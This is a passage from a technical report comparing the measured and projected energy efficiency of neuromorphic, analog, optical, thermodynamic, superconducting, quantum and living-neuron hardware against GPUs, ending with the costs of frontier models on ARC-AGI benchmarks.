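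Working spiking networks tend to fire too often to save much energy. Yan and colleagues trained spiking and conventional versions of an image classifier called VGG16 and put the observed firing rates into their energy model. On a set of small photographs, with three time steps and a firing rate of 5.5 percent, the spiking version used about 1 percent less energy than the conventional one at similar accuracy. With five steps and a rate of 7.1 percent, it used 41 percent more. Spiking language networks fired at 31 to 36 percent on seven text tasks and used one and a half times the energy of their conventional versions. A spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 with fifteen steps used 3.8 times as much. At such high firing rates, sending every time slot, including the empty ones, takes less energy than sending only the spikes, but sending fifteen one-bit slots still takes nearly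 four times as much energy as sending one 4-bit number.

These energies are calculated, and they depend on how the network encodes its numbers. When Yan and colleagues let each active neuron fire only once and encoded the value in the spike's timing, the spiking image classifier used less energy than the conventional one in seven of twelve cases. With the original code, it used less energy in all twelve when sending a spike took no more energy per bit than sending ordinary data. So better chips could change the threshold a lot. But the model leaves out the energy used by control circuits, which probably biases the comparison in favor of the spiking network.

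Many published energy savings come from a cruder calculation that assigns a fixed amount of energy to each arithmetic operation. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) reports that its spiking network uses 12.5 times less energy than an ordinary network, assuming 4.6 picojoules for each multiplication with addition and 0.9 for each addition alone. It estimates data movement separately and finds that the spiking network uses slightly more energy for that, but still less overall. *STEP* (2025), a test platform for spiking versions of the transformer (the design behind most language models), compares a spiking model with a low-precision non-spiking counterpart. The spiking model uses slightly less energy for arithmetic but more in total once memory access is included.

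### Loihi, from control tasks to a language model

Measurements on real chips avoid some of these assumptions, but a claimed energy saving still depends on which baseline chip was used and how busy it was, whether the two systems were equally accurate, and how much of the machine the power meter covered.

*Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi*, a 2021 review by Intel's Mike Davies and colleagues, reports mixed results from the company's first Loihi chip. Standard deep networks gained little or nothing from the chip. Networks designed around feedback, spike timing and sparse activity did much better, and on some problems in control, optimisation and graph search they used orders of magnitude less energy and time than conventional methods. Those are useful niches, but today's leading AI models look much more like the standard deep networks.

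Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters (stored numbers, mostly weights) to the successor chip. The model avoids matrix multiplication. Each of its main weights is either zero or a fixed amount, positive or negative, so the chip can add, subtract or skip. A transformer's record of earlier words grows as it reads, but this model keeps a state of fixed size, which suits a chip with little memory. Its neurons send each other 16-bit numbers rather than single pulses, so the experiment tests local memory and a simplified model better than it tests spiking.

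The model occupied 24 chips, one per block. The table gives each machine's best figures across the text lengths tested, with one user at a time. "Reading" means processing the prompt, where the machine can work on many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. "Writing" means producing new tokens one by one. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

| Model and hardware | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, millijoules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, millijoules per token |
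|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| Same architecture, H100 | 13.5 | 9,800 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Llama-style model, 400 million parameters, Jetson | 15.2 | 719 | 3,153 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, 500 million parameters, Jetson | 15.4 | 785 | 3,861 | 4.4 |

Loihi 2 generates text almost three times as fast as the Jetson with a little over half the energy, but the models compared differ in accuracy. On six tests of language and common sense, the adapted model averages about 40 percent and Qwen averages 51, while guessing would score about 33. The Jetson also ran its models at 16-bit precision, without the compression that the Loihi version received. The Loihi system left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back, and including them would raise its chip count from 24 to 31.

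The energy comparison with the H100 depends heavily on how busy the GPU is. The H100 uses 24 times as much energy per token as Loihi 2 when writing, but a quarter as much when reading long texts. The hardware and model don't change between the two tasks; the ratio changes because long texts keep the GPU busier. When writing, the H100 produced only 13.5 tokens a second, far slower than a company serving many users would run it. Its memory would allow over 4,000, because it can read the model's weights, about 0.74 gigabytes at 16 bits, in a fifth of a millisecond.

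Extrapolating from small prototypes can greatly underestimate energy use. From tests on one chip, Abreu and colleagues estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token, but the 24-chip system used almost seven times that. They describe the implementation as preliminary and expect further optimisation to close most of the gap.

### IBM's NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip is the strongest demonstration so far. Its one brain-inspired feature is placing memory beside the processing, and it uses ordinary low-precision arithmetic rather than spikes. It has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, and it keeps all of a network's weights on the chip while the network runs.

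*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running IBM's Granite 3.3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 84 cards in six servers. The model was too large for one chip, so the team split it across the cards, each of which passed its results to the next. The system served 28 users at once, gave each a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, and produced 10,341 tokens a second overall. With its weights compressed to 4 bits, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, against 56.4 for the original 16-bit version. To recover the accuracy lost in compression, the team retrained it on eight H100s, which took up to two weeks.

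DeBole and colleagues measured 10 kilowatts for the whole system, including servers and fans, or about 1 joule per token. The cards had a power budget of 50 watts each, 4.2 kilowatts in all, so more than half of the power went to the rest of the system. An earlier NorthPole result, for a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 cards, included only the cards' power, 672 watts. Adding a server of the type used in the new system, which draws 615 watts while idle, would nearly double that figure.

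They did not run the model on a GPU for comparison, but the H100 figures given earlier allow a rough estimate. With 8-bit weights the model fills 8 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in 2.4 milliseconds. The chip must also read the users' conversations, and it sometimes sits idle. If each round of 28 tokens, one per user, therefore takes four times as long, the H100 produces about 2,900 tokens a second. At 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that is about 0.5 joules per token, half of NorthPole's figure. Adding more users would further reduce the energy per token.

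On this estimate, NorthPole's advantage is speed for each user, who would wait more than three times as long for a token from the H100. Some customers will pay for that speed, but it is a different benefit from cheap computation. NorthPole would probably compare better if both chips were made on the same process, since it uses an older 12-nanometre process and the H100 uses a 5-nanometre one.

### SpiNNaker 2 and specification sheets

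For other chips, the usual comparison is peak speed divided by power. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists 15 trillion operations a second per watt for Loihi 2, 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker 2 (a commercial digital neuromorphic chip) and 5.65 trillion for the H100 GPU. Even on these peak figures, Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the H100, and SpiNNaker 2 is only 13 percent more efficient, though it is made with an older 22-nanometre process.

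None of these figures measures performance on a complete task. The H100's figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy, which rarely happens, and operations on the three chips may do different amounts of useful work. The figure for IBM's older TrueNorth can't be compared with these because it counts synaptic events. Katti and colleagues describe two applications: a SpiNNaker-based system that recognises routes through vegetation by imitating ants, and an insect-sized drone steered by an Intel Loihi chip that turns camera input into motor commands. Both tasks benefit from a small, light computer that reacts quickly, as do the robots in James's argument.

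### Spiking language models

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the best-known attempt to build a large language model with spikes. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) present versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. They started from Qwen2.5, an existing Chinese model, replaced parts of its architecture, and continued its training on hundreds of GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. The models also run on GPUs, which represent a neuron's output as the number of spikes it would have sent and multiply by that number in the usual way.

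The 7-billion-parameter version begins its answer to a 4-million-token prompt over a hundred times sooner than a standard transformer. It is faster because it handles long texts with less computation, using a method that also works in models without spikes. In the spike sequences, 69 percent of the slots are empty. This sparsity could save energy on a suitable chip, but it has no benefit on a GPU here.

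*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which has 5 billion parameters. Converting it from Qwen3 was very cheap, taking under 7,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100. It averages 66.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 69.6 for the base version of Qwen3. The paper also claims a 46.5 percent power saving on neuromorphic hardware, but that figure comes from a simulated matrix-multiplication circuit, not from a chip running the model. The circuit draws 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for an ordinary 8-bit design at the same clock speed.

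The spiking circuit's lower power would save no energy if the same multiplication took 1.9 times as long. Its firing rate of 36 percent is also far from the sparse activity that gives spiking chips their advantage, although the 5.7 percent threshold from Yan and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because the model codes its numbers differently from the networks they analysed. The circuit's area is more promising, because it is 71 percent smaller than the ordinary design's. That could make chips cheaper, and the purchase price matters more than electricity in the costs worked out earlier.

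### The largest machines

Headlines about the largest neuromorphic machines tend to give neuron counts. Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold about a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, presented in August 2025, has about 2 billion neurons. These counts measure how large a network each machine can hold, and the artificial neurons are far simpler than biological ones.

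The machines have run more modest workloads. When Intel announced Hala Point, it emphasised the machine's peak speed on conventional deep networks. The language model that Abreu and colleagues put on Loihi 2 would occupy about a fiftieth of Hala Point. Darwin Monkey's developers reported that it had run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on reasoning and mathematics, and had simulated animal brains of various sizes. The demonstration is interesting, but showing a saving would require test scores, speeds and a comparison with an efficiently used GPU running the same model.

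In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a roadmap published in *Nature* in January 2025, Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that the field needs more than larger systems. They call for large systems that exploit sparsity as the brain does, and for a wider ecosystem around the chips, including common benchmarks and programming tools that outsiders can use. Katti and colleagues identify similar problems a year later. They write that spiking networks are still hard to train and program, that few commercial tasks suit them, and that neuromorphic chips lack the hardware, software and batching needed to work beside GPUs in data centres. They consider such use unlikely in the near term.

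### The distance to a frontier-size model

Developers seldom publish the size of their leading models. Katti and colleagues put GPT-4, released in 2023, at over a trillion parameters, so a trillion is a reasonable round number for the comparison.

Loihi 2 is far from being able to run a trillion-parameter model. At 31 chips for 370 million parameters, each chip holds about 12 million, so a trillion would need some 84,000 chips, or 73 machines the size of Hala Point. NorthPole is much closer. DeBole and colleagues worked out how to place a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI on 440 cards in two racks, though they did not run it. At the same ratio of cards to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 3,700 cards, which would fill 13 racks. At the measured power per card, they would draw over 400 kilowatts, which a data centre could easily supply.

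Fitting users' conversations in memory is harder. The 84-card system can handle 28 users with 2,048 tokens each, or 14 with 4,096 each, for a total of about 57,000 tokens. Some leading models accept a million tokens from a single user. Long documents and long-running work would therefore need either many more cards or external memory, and external memory would bring back the bottleneck that NorthPole was designed to avoid.

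Researchers also used GPUs to train or retrain the SpikingBrain and NorthPole models, and Katti and colleagues note that most neuromorphic chips still depend on models trained on other hardware. For now, neuromorphic hardware could make an AGI cheaper to run but not to train.

Even the effect on running cost is uncertain, because Loihi 2 and NorthPole are research chips with no market rental price to use in the cost formula. Lower energy use alone would reduce that cost only slightly, since electricity makes up only about $10 of the $390 an hour in the earlier example.

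## Measurements on analog, optical, thermodynamic, quantum and living hardware

Loihi 2 and NorthPole still compute with digital switches. Other designs do arithmetic with a physical process, such as currents merging in a wire or light falling on a detector, and some of their designers claim 10,000-fold energy savings. Claims that large usually apply to one part of a computer, or to a machine that exists only in simulation. The savings measured on whole tasks are much lower, and the tasks tested are small.

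### Multiplying with currents

In analog in-memory computing, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily the device lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up:

current in the wire = (conductance 1 × voltage 1) + (conductance 2 × voltage 2) + …

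A neural network layer computes this same sum for each output. With conductances of 2 and 5 microsiemens and voltages of 0.3 and 0.1 volts, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes. An array with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 such multiplications in one step without moving any weights. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two devices.

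The main obstacle is converting between digital and analog signals. The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to turn every input number into a voltage or a pulse and every output current back into a number. The circuits that digitise the outputs take so much power and space that they can cancel much of the saving.

IBM has published the most useful measurements. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes running a speech network with 45 million weights on five analog chips. Each chip has 34 arrays of phase-change devices. These contain a material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass, and electrical pulses set how much of it is in each state. Inputs arrive as pulses of varying length, and a capacitor on each column collects the charge.

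The table shows how the efficiency fell as the team counted more of the machine. (One operation per joule is the same as one operation a second per watt.)

| What the figure includes | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|
| One analog tile at its peak | 20.0 |
| The best of the five chips | 12.4 |
| All five chips on the speech network | 7.09 |
| The five chips plus digital processing | 6.94 |

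The chips lost almost two-thirds of the tile's efficiency, mostly because they had to move data between tiles and left some tiles partly empty. The last row is also partly an estimate, because the chips have no digital processors. An ordinary computer did the remaining 1 percent or so of the operations, and the team calculated how much energy built-in circuits would have used for them.

Ambrogio and colleagues report that the system is 14 times as energy-efficient as the best entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. It is only about a fifth more efficient than the H100's peak of 5.65 trillion operations per joule. That second comparison is harsh, because an H100 rarely reaches its peak and IBM made these chips on an older 14-nanometre process.

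The analog version also made more mistakes, getting 9.3 percent of words wrong compared with 7.5 percent for the original software. The team had spread the most sensitive layer over extra rows to average out the noise. Without that correction, the error rate was 9.5 percent, and it rose to 9.9 percent after a week because phase-change devices drift.

Other analog chips have reached similar efficiencies. IBM's 64-core HERMES chip, which can caption photographs, performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule when it reads its weights quickly but less precisely. Katti and colleagues also list its more precise mode, which performs 2.48 trillion, less than half the H100's peak. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes a Mythic chip that stores 80 million weights in flash memory and performs up to 25 trillion operations a second on 3 to 4 watts, or about 6 to 8 trillion per joule.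 NeuRRAM, a research chip with 48 cores of resistive memory, uses 2.3 times less energy than its digital counterparts, according to *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing*.

All of these chips are small. One of IBM's speech chips holds at most 17.8 million weights, so a model with a trillion would need about 56,000 of them. The chips also can't run a model by loading one part at a time, as a GPU can, because reprogramming phase-change devices is slow and wears them out. Operators have to load every weight in advance and leave it there.

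### Language models on noisy arrays

Nobody has yet run a large language model entirely on analog chips, so the evidence about accuracy comes from simulations that add realistic noise to a digital model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024), co-written by IBM researchers, added such noise to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On one reasoning test, the noisy model scored 38 percent. Training a small set of extra weights to compensate raised the score to 71 percent, still about 15 points below the digital model.

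*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why language models are so sensitive to noise. A standard model writes one token at a time based on what it has already written, so an early error affects everything after it. The paper suggests using diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and revise it over several passes. In simulations with noise calibrated on real silicon, more passes brought the results closer to those without noise. But every pass takes time and energy, which reduces the advantage that justified using an analog chip.

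Adapting a model on the analog chip itself is harder still, because a device has a limited number of conductance levels and training makes many changes smaller than the step between two levels. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) accumulate these small changes until they are large enough to write to the device. They keep the original weights fixed and train only a small set of added ones, since retraining a whole model for each kind of hardware would be expensive.

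### The 2025 design for analog attention

Most of a network's weights stay the same while it runs, which suits analog memory. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* points out that attention, the step in which a language model uses the earlier text, doesn't fit this pattern. For each token, the model calculates a key and a value and stores them. It then compares the newest token's query with all the stored keys and uses the resulting scores to mix the values. The hardware therefore has to write new numbers at every token, which is too often for phase-change devices.

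Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, designed a circuit for this step from gain cells, which store a number as the voltage on a small capacitor. It works as follows:

1. Short pulses write the new token's key into one array and its value into another.
2. The query enters the array of keys as pulses whose lengths represent its numbers. While a pulse lasts, each cell passes a current that depends on its stored voltage.
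3. The currents add up along each wire, and a small circuit turns the collected charge into a new pulse. The length of this pulse is the score.
4. The scores go straight into the array of values, and a counter digitises the final result.

The signal stays analog between the two multiplications, so the circuit avoids the usual converters. One attention head (a language model runs many side by side) takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per token. Leroux and colleagues calculate that the circuit is 100 times faster than an H100 and uses 70,000 times less energy.

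The 70,000-fold energy saving comes from a simulated circuit, not a built one, and covers only attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Twelve heads at 6.1 nanojoules each use 73 nanojoules, which implies that the H100 GPU used about 5 millijoules. But reading the 1.6 million numbers in those heads' record should take only about 0.13 millijoules at the 80 picojoules per number given earlier, and the arithmetic adds very little. Most of the GPU's energy was probably overhead from running a tiny calculation on a huge chip. Against a busy GPU, the saving would be closer to 1,700-fold, which is still very large but a fortieth of the headline figure.

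Digital control and routing use 4 of the circuit's own 6.1 nanojoules, so better analog cells could cut its energy use by a third at most.

The capacitors also leak, losing about two-thirds of their voltage in 5 milliseconds. This hardly matters in the simulation, where a token takes less than a microsecond, but at NorthPole's pace of 2.8 milliseconds per token, the cells would lose over 40 percent of their voltage before the next token. Cells with oxide transistors can hold their charge for seconds. In the preprint of the same work, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) based the chip's area on these newer cells but simulated its speed and energy with ordinary silicon ones.

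The accuracy results are encouraging. GPT-2 averaged 41.8 percent on six language tests with the analog circuit's limits included, compared with 43.0 for the public version. A larger, 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 51.7 percent, compared with 55.1 for the public model and 50.2 for a digital model with the same training.

### From one part to the whole system

Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that large savings for a whole model would require improving every component. A short calculation shows why. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 60 percent of a computer's energy, and new hardware makes that step 100 times cheaper. The other 40 percent stays as it was:

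new energy = 0.40 + (0.60 ÷ 100) = 0.406 of the old energy

The whole computer's energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.406, or about 2.5. Cutting the multiplication step's energy use by a factor of 70,000 would hardly raise that figure, because the limit is still about 2.5 even if multiplication uses no energy. For a tenfold improvement, the step would have to account for at least 90 percent of the computer's original energy use.

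In the hundred-chip example, a 2.5-fold saving on electricity would take only $6 an hour off the total of $392.

The IBM speech network suits analog hardware well because it does 325 analog operations for every digital one, so the digital part hardly lowered its efficiency. Language models are less suitable because they use attention and because their designers keep changing the operations between the large multiplications.

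### The Cambridge memristor of 2026

In *HfO2-based memristive synapses with asymmetrically extended p-n heterointerfaces* (March 2026), Bakhit, Xie and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, presented a new device for storing analog weights. Most hafnium oxide memristors work by growing and breaking a thin conducting filament, which forms at random, so each device behaves slightly differently. The team added strontium and titanium to the oxide so that it forms a junction with the layer below. Voltage pulses move charge at this junction, raising or lowering an energy barrier, which gradually changes the conductance.

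Measurements on 50 devices show little variation, and a single device can be set to hundreds of conductance levels. A rough estimate of the energy per update is 0.045 to 2.5 picojoules. An H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, so the device doesn't clearly use less energy than digital arithmetic, though an update and an operation are different things.

The 70 percent figure in New Atlas' *Brain-inspired chip could reduce AI energy use by 70%* comes from earlier work on hardware that combines memory and processing. Bakhit and colleagues cite that figure but did not measure the saving themselves, and they leave a demonstration with a full network for the future. Even if the figure holds, it is a 3.3-fold reduction, far smaller than the gap between computers and brains that the article begins with.

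According to New Atlas, making the device takes temperatures of around 700 °C, more than standard chip manufacturing can tolerate. The devices in the experiments were 25 to 100 micrometres across. A billion of the smallest would cover about half a square metre, so the design is practical only if it still works when made hundreds of times narrower. The team checked the intermediate levels for only a few hundred seconds, but a finished model's weights have to last for months.

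Katti and colleagues favour another device, an aluminium scandium nitride diode that can store 3 to 5 bits. Researchers have built a 2-kilobyte array of these diodes. An 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights needs 4 gigabytes to store them, two million times as much.

### Optical processors

Light can also multiply an input by a weight. A beam's brightness represents the input, and a filter lets through a fraction of the light equal to the weight, so the brightness that comes out is the product. A detector that receives several beams adds their brightness together. The beams lose little energy on the way and can share a path without disturbing each other, but modulators, detectors and converters all need electricity.

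The most complete optical processor comes from the start-up Lightmatter, which reported it in *Nature* in April 2025. It combines six chips in one package, and it ran existing neural networks for recognising images, processing language and playing Atari games with almost the accuracy of ordinary digital arithmetic. Earlier optical processors had mostly run simpler demonstrations. Lightmatter reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light.

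That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Ho and colleagues estimate 1.4 trillion for the H100 at the same precision, so the optical processor is only about 60 percent as efficient as the GPU. The optical processor is an early prototype being compared with a mature product, but it did show that computing with light can be accurate enough.

Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Nature* in September 2025, is designed to avoid the converters. Tiny LEDs send the inputs as light, a panel like the one in a digital projector applies the weights, and light sensors add up the results. Analog electronics then feed the results back to the LEDs, and the loop repeats until the signal stops changing. The machine needs to digitise only the final answer. This suits problems whose solution is a stable state, including some neural networks and certain kinds of optimisation.

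Microsoft's prototype sorted small images of digits and clothes with a network of up to 4,096 weights, which it had to process in pieces. For larger problems, such as reconstructing a medical scan, the team used a digital simulation of the machine. Microsoft projects that a much larger future version would perform about 500 trillion operations per joule, making it around a hundred times more efficient than a GPU.

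Memory remains the hardest problem for optical hardware. In *The Dimensionality Gap*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Mishra (2026) notes that optical systems still keep their weights in electronic memory, so they have to convert signals between electronic and optical form. Mishra concludes that light is better suited for now to carrying signals between processors than to computing.

The preprint also makes a broader case against conventional hardware. By its estimate, simulating a brain's 86 billion neurons would require moving 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, about 1,400 times what an H100's memory can deliver. Renting 1,400 H100s would cost about $5,500 an hour, and the true cost could be 10 to 100 times higher because the simulation would read memory in a scattered order. This supports the claim that brain simulation would be ruinously expensive. But Mishra calls these limits minimum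 requirements, not proofs of impossibility, and grants that AGI may not need brain-like hardware.

### Thermodynamic hardware

The basic element of thermodynamic hardware, which draws random samples from electrical noise, is a circuit that keeps flipping between zero and one. A control signal x sets how often it is at one:

probability of one = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

When the control signal x is 0, the circuit spends half its time at one, and when x is 2, it spends about 88 percent of its time there. If each circuit's control signal depends on the states of its neighbours, the network moves randomly among patterns, visiting some more often than others. Designers choose the connections so that the most frequent patterns are good answers, such as plausible images.

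The American start-up Extropic claimed in October 2025 that thermodynamic hardware could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It had built and measured some of the components, including a random-bit circuit made of ordinary transistors, but not the complete machine. Its researchers simulated the sampling network on GPUs and calculated the energy use from a model of the circuits. The test was also easy, because it used small grey pictures of clothes, a standard exercise for beginners. It does not show that the method can match a modern image generator, let alone a language model.

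Another company, Normal Computing, has measured a complete task on real hardware. Its circuit board has eight noisy electrical oscillators, coupled so that their average fluctuations give the inverse of a matrix. The board inverted eight-by-eight matrices, which any phone can do instantly. The company expects an advantage over GPUs only with far more oscillators.

The main obstacle may be the models themselves. Leading AI systems use nearly all their energy on matrix multiplication and very little on drawing random numbers. To benefit, developers would have to replace these systems with models that compute mainly by sampling, and nobody has shown that such models can perform comparably.

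### Superconducting and reversible logic

Some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero. Superconducting logic uses junctions between such metals as switches. A team at Yokohama National University built a simple 4-bit processor from about 20,000 of these junctions and reported an energy of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switch. That is half the Landauer limit at room temperature, but it does not violate the limit, which falls with temperature and is only 4 × 10⁻²³ joules at the processor's operating temperature of 4.2 kelvin.

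Cooling cancels most of the efficiency gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2, or about 70 watts, to remove one watt of heat at 4.2 kelvin, and real ones need several hundred to a thousand. The Yokohama team estimated that its logic would be about 80 times more efficient than a comparable semiconductor after cooling, or about 80,000 times before cooling if removing each watt of heat takes a thousand watts.

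Both figures cover switching and exclude the large memory an AI model needs. Superconducting memory is still far less dense than ordinary memory, and superconducting circuits are bulky. If a machine had to fetch its weights from conventional chips outside the refrigerator, it would have the usual overhead of moving data.

Reversible logic works at room temperature and saves energy by charging its wires slowly. Instead of the usual ½CV², charging a wire over a time t, through a resistance R, wastes only about

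(RC ÷ t) × CV²

so taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The London start-up Vaire Computing made a test chip in 2025 that recovers part of the energy in an arithmetic circuit, though far from all of it.

Slower chips do less work, however, so the same job needs more of them. If each chip in the hundred-chip example ran at a tenth of its speed, the job would take a thousand chips. Electricity would fall from $10 an hour to about $1, but all other costs would rise from $382 to $3,820. Reversible logic only makes sense if chips become very cheap or electricity very expensive.

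### Quantum computers

A quantum computer works on superpositions of many possible answers, but a measurement returns only one, so it cannot try them all and read out the best. The programmer has to arrange the operations so that wrong answers cancel out and right ones reinforce each other, which works only for problems with a suitable structure. The clearest examples are factoring large numbers and simulating molecules and materials, where the best known conventional methods become impractically slow as the problem grows.

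Quantum computers have a smaller advantage in general searches. Finding one item among a million takes an ordinary computer about 500,000 tries on average and a quantum computer fewer than a thousand steps. But each quantum step takes far longer, especially with error correction, so an ordinary computer is faster unless the search is enormous.

Neural networks mostly lack the structure that quantum computers need. The example layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and a quantum computer would first have to load them. Loading them one after another, at an optimistic 100 nanoseconds each, would take ten seconds. An H100 reads them in 60 microseconds and needs even less time for the arithmetic. A quantum memory that could load all the weights at once would avoid this delay, but no one has built one of useful size. The quantum computer would also have to repeat the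 calculation many times to read out all 10,000 results.

Google reported the best-known recent quantum speed-up in October 2025. Its Willow chip finished a calculation about the behaviour of a quantum system 13,000 times faster than Google's estimate for one of the fastest supercomputers. This kind of calculation may become useful in chemistry, but it doesn't affect the cost of running a language model. An AGI might send a chemistry problem to a quantum computer, as a human chemist would, while itself running on ordinary chips.

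### Living neurons

Living hardware uses neurons grown from stem cells or animal tissue on electrodes that stimulate the cells and record their spikes. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs described a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons that learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and noise after a miss. Rallies became longer within five minutes, but the cells still played poorly.

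In 2025 the company began selling a machine called the CL1, with its own life support, for about $35,000. It keeps the neurons alive for up to six months. Spread over six months of continuous use, the price is about $8 an hour, twice the rent of an H100, for something that has learned only simple tasks. (The buyer can put new cells in the machine afterwards, which lowers the figure.)

The machine is another case where one part is much more energy-efficient than the whole system. At the brain's rate of 20 watts for 86 billion neurons, 800,000 neurons use about 0.2 milliwatts. Cortical Labs says a rack of 30 machines uses up to a kilowatt, or about 30 watts per machine. Life support and electronics therefore use more than 100,000 times as much power as the cells. A larger culture would spread this overhead across more neurons, but neurons in a thick layer die without blood vessels to bring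 them oxygen. A culture's learning is also lost when it dies, as in Hinton's mortal computation.

### Projections for six kinds of hardware

In their April 2026 survey, Katti and colleagues use trends and theoretical estimates to project how far six classes of hardware could improve energy efficiency. The classes are conventional digital chips, analog chips, digital-analog hybrids, neuromorphic chips, quantum processors attached to ordinary computers, and fault-tolerant quantum computers, which correct their own errors.

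They think analog and hybrid designs, including neuromorphic chips that compute in memory, could plausibly become 10 to 100 times more efficient over the next 10 to 20 years. They put the gain from fault-tolerant quantum computers at a factor of 10,000 to a million, but only on narrow classes of problem and probably not before the second half of the century. They expect conventional chips to run into limits on switching energy and wiring.

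Katti and colleagues measure their projected 10- to 100-fold improvement against a 28-nanometre digital process as it stood in 2020. The H100 already uses a 5-nanometre process, so digital chips have already made part of that gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could still improve about 207-fold on the H100, though that is a physical ceiling and not a forecast.

At present prices, analog hardware would lower the cost of AGI much more by making chips cheaper per useful operation than by saving electricity, but none of these measurements includes chip prices.

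| Technology | Measured gain | Task size | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog in-memory, IBM speech chips | 14 times the best MLPerf entry, with digital part estimated | 45 million weights | Research chips |
| Analog attention, Leroux and colleagues | None; 70,000 times for attention alone in simulation | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Simulated circuit |
| Cambridge memristor | None on a task | Single devices | Laboratory device |
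| Optical, Lightmatter | None; about 0.6 times the H100's efficiency | Existing image, language and game networks | Prototype processor |
| Optical, Microsoft | None; about 100 times projected | 4,096 weights | Laboratory prototype |
| Thermodynamic, Extropic | None; 10,000 times in simulation | Small pictures of clothes | Test circuits |
| Superconducting, Yokohama | About 80 times after cooling, estimated for logic only | 4-bit processor | Laboratory chip |
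| Reversible, Vaire | Part of the switching energy recovered | One arithmetic circuit | Test chip |
| Quantum, Google | 13,000 times faster, against an estimated supercomputer time | One physics calculation | Research processor |
| Living neurons, Cortical Labs | None | Simplified Pong | On sale to researchers |

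## What deployed systems cost on conventional hardware

The leading AI models of late 2026 run on digital chips, so their abilities and prices are direct evidence of what conventional hardware can do and what it costs. If one of these models completes a task, the task doesn't need a new kind of hardware. Tasks that none of them has completed may or may not need it, because the problem may be the models' training rather than the chips.

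### What the models can do

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the model has since been tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which carries forward only the notes the model saves. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. In July the best score was 30.2 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

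The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the higher score. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and notes that the games have fixed rules and closed goals. A perfect score on them is also weak evidence that a model can do most paid work.

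Astra was also far more expensive than a person at these games. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses. At that rate, the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts, many times the number of games in the test. ARC Prize also says a tester's brain uses only 0.6 cents of energy per session, and calls this a closer comparison with AI. But it is the wrong comparison for affordability, because hiring a person costs far more than the energy their brain uses.

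### The price of a high score, first and later

Such prices can fall fast, as they did on ARC-AGI-1, an older test from the same foundation. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 became the first language model to do well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports 75.7 percent with six samples per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

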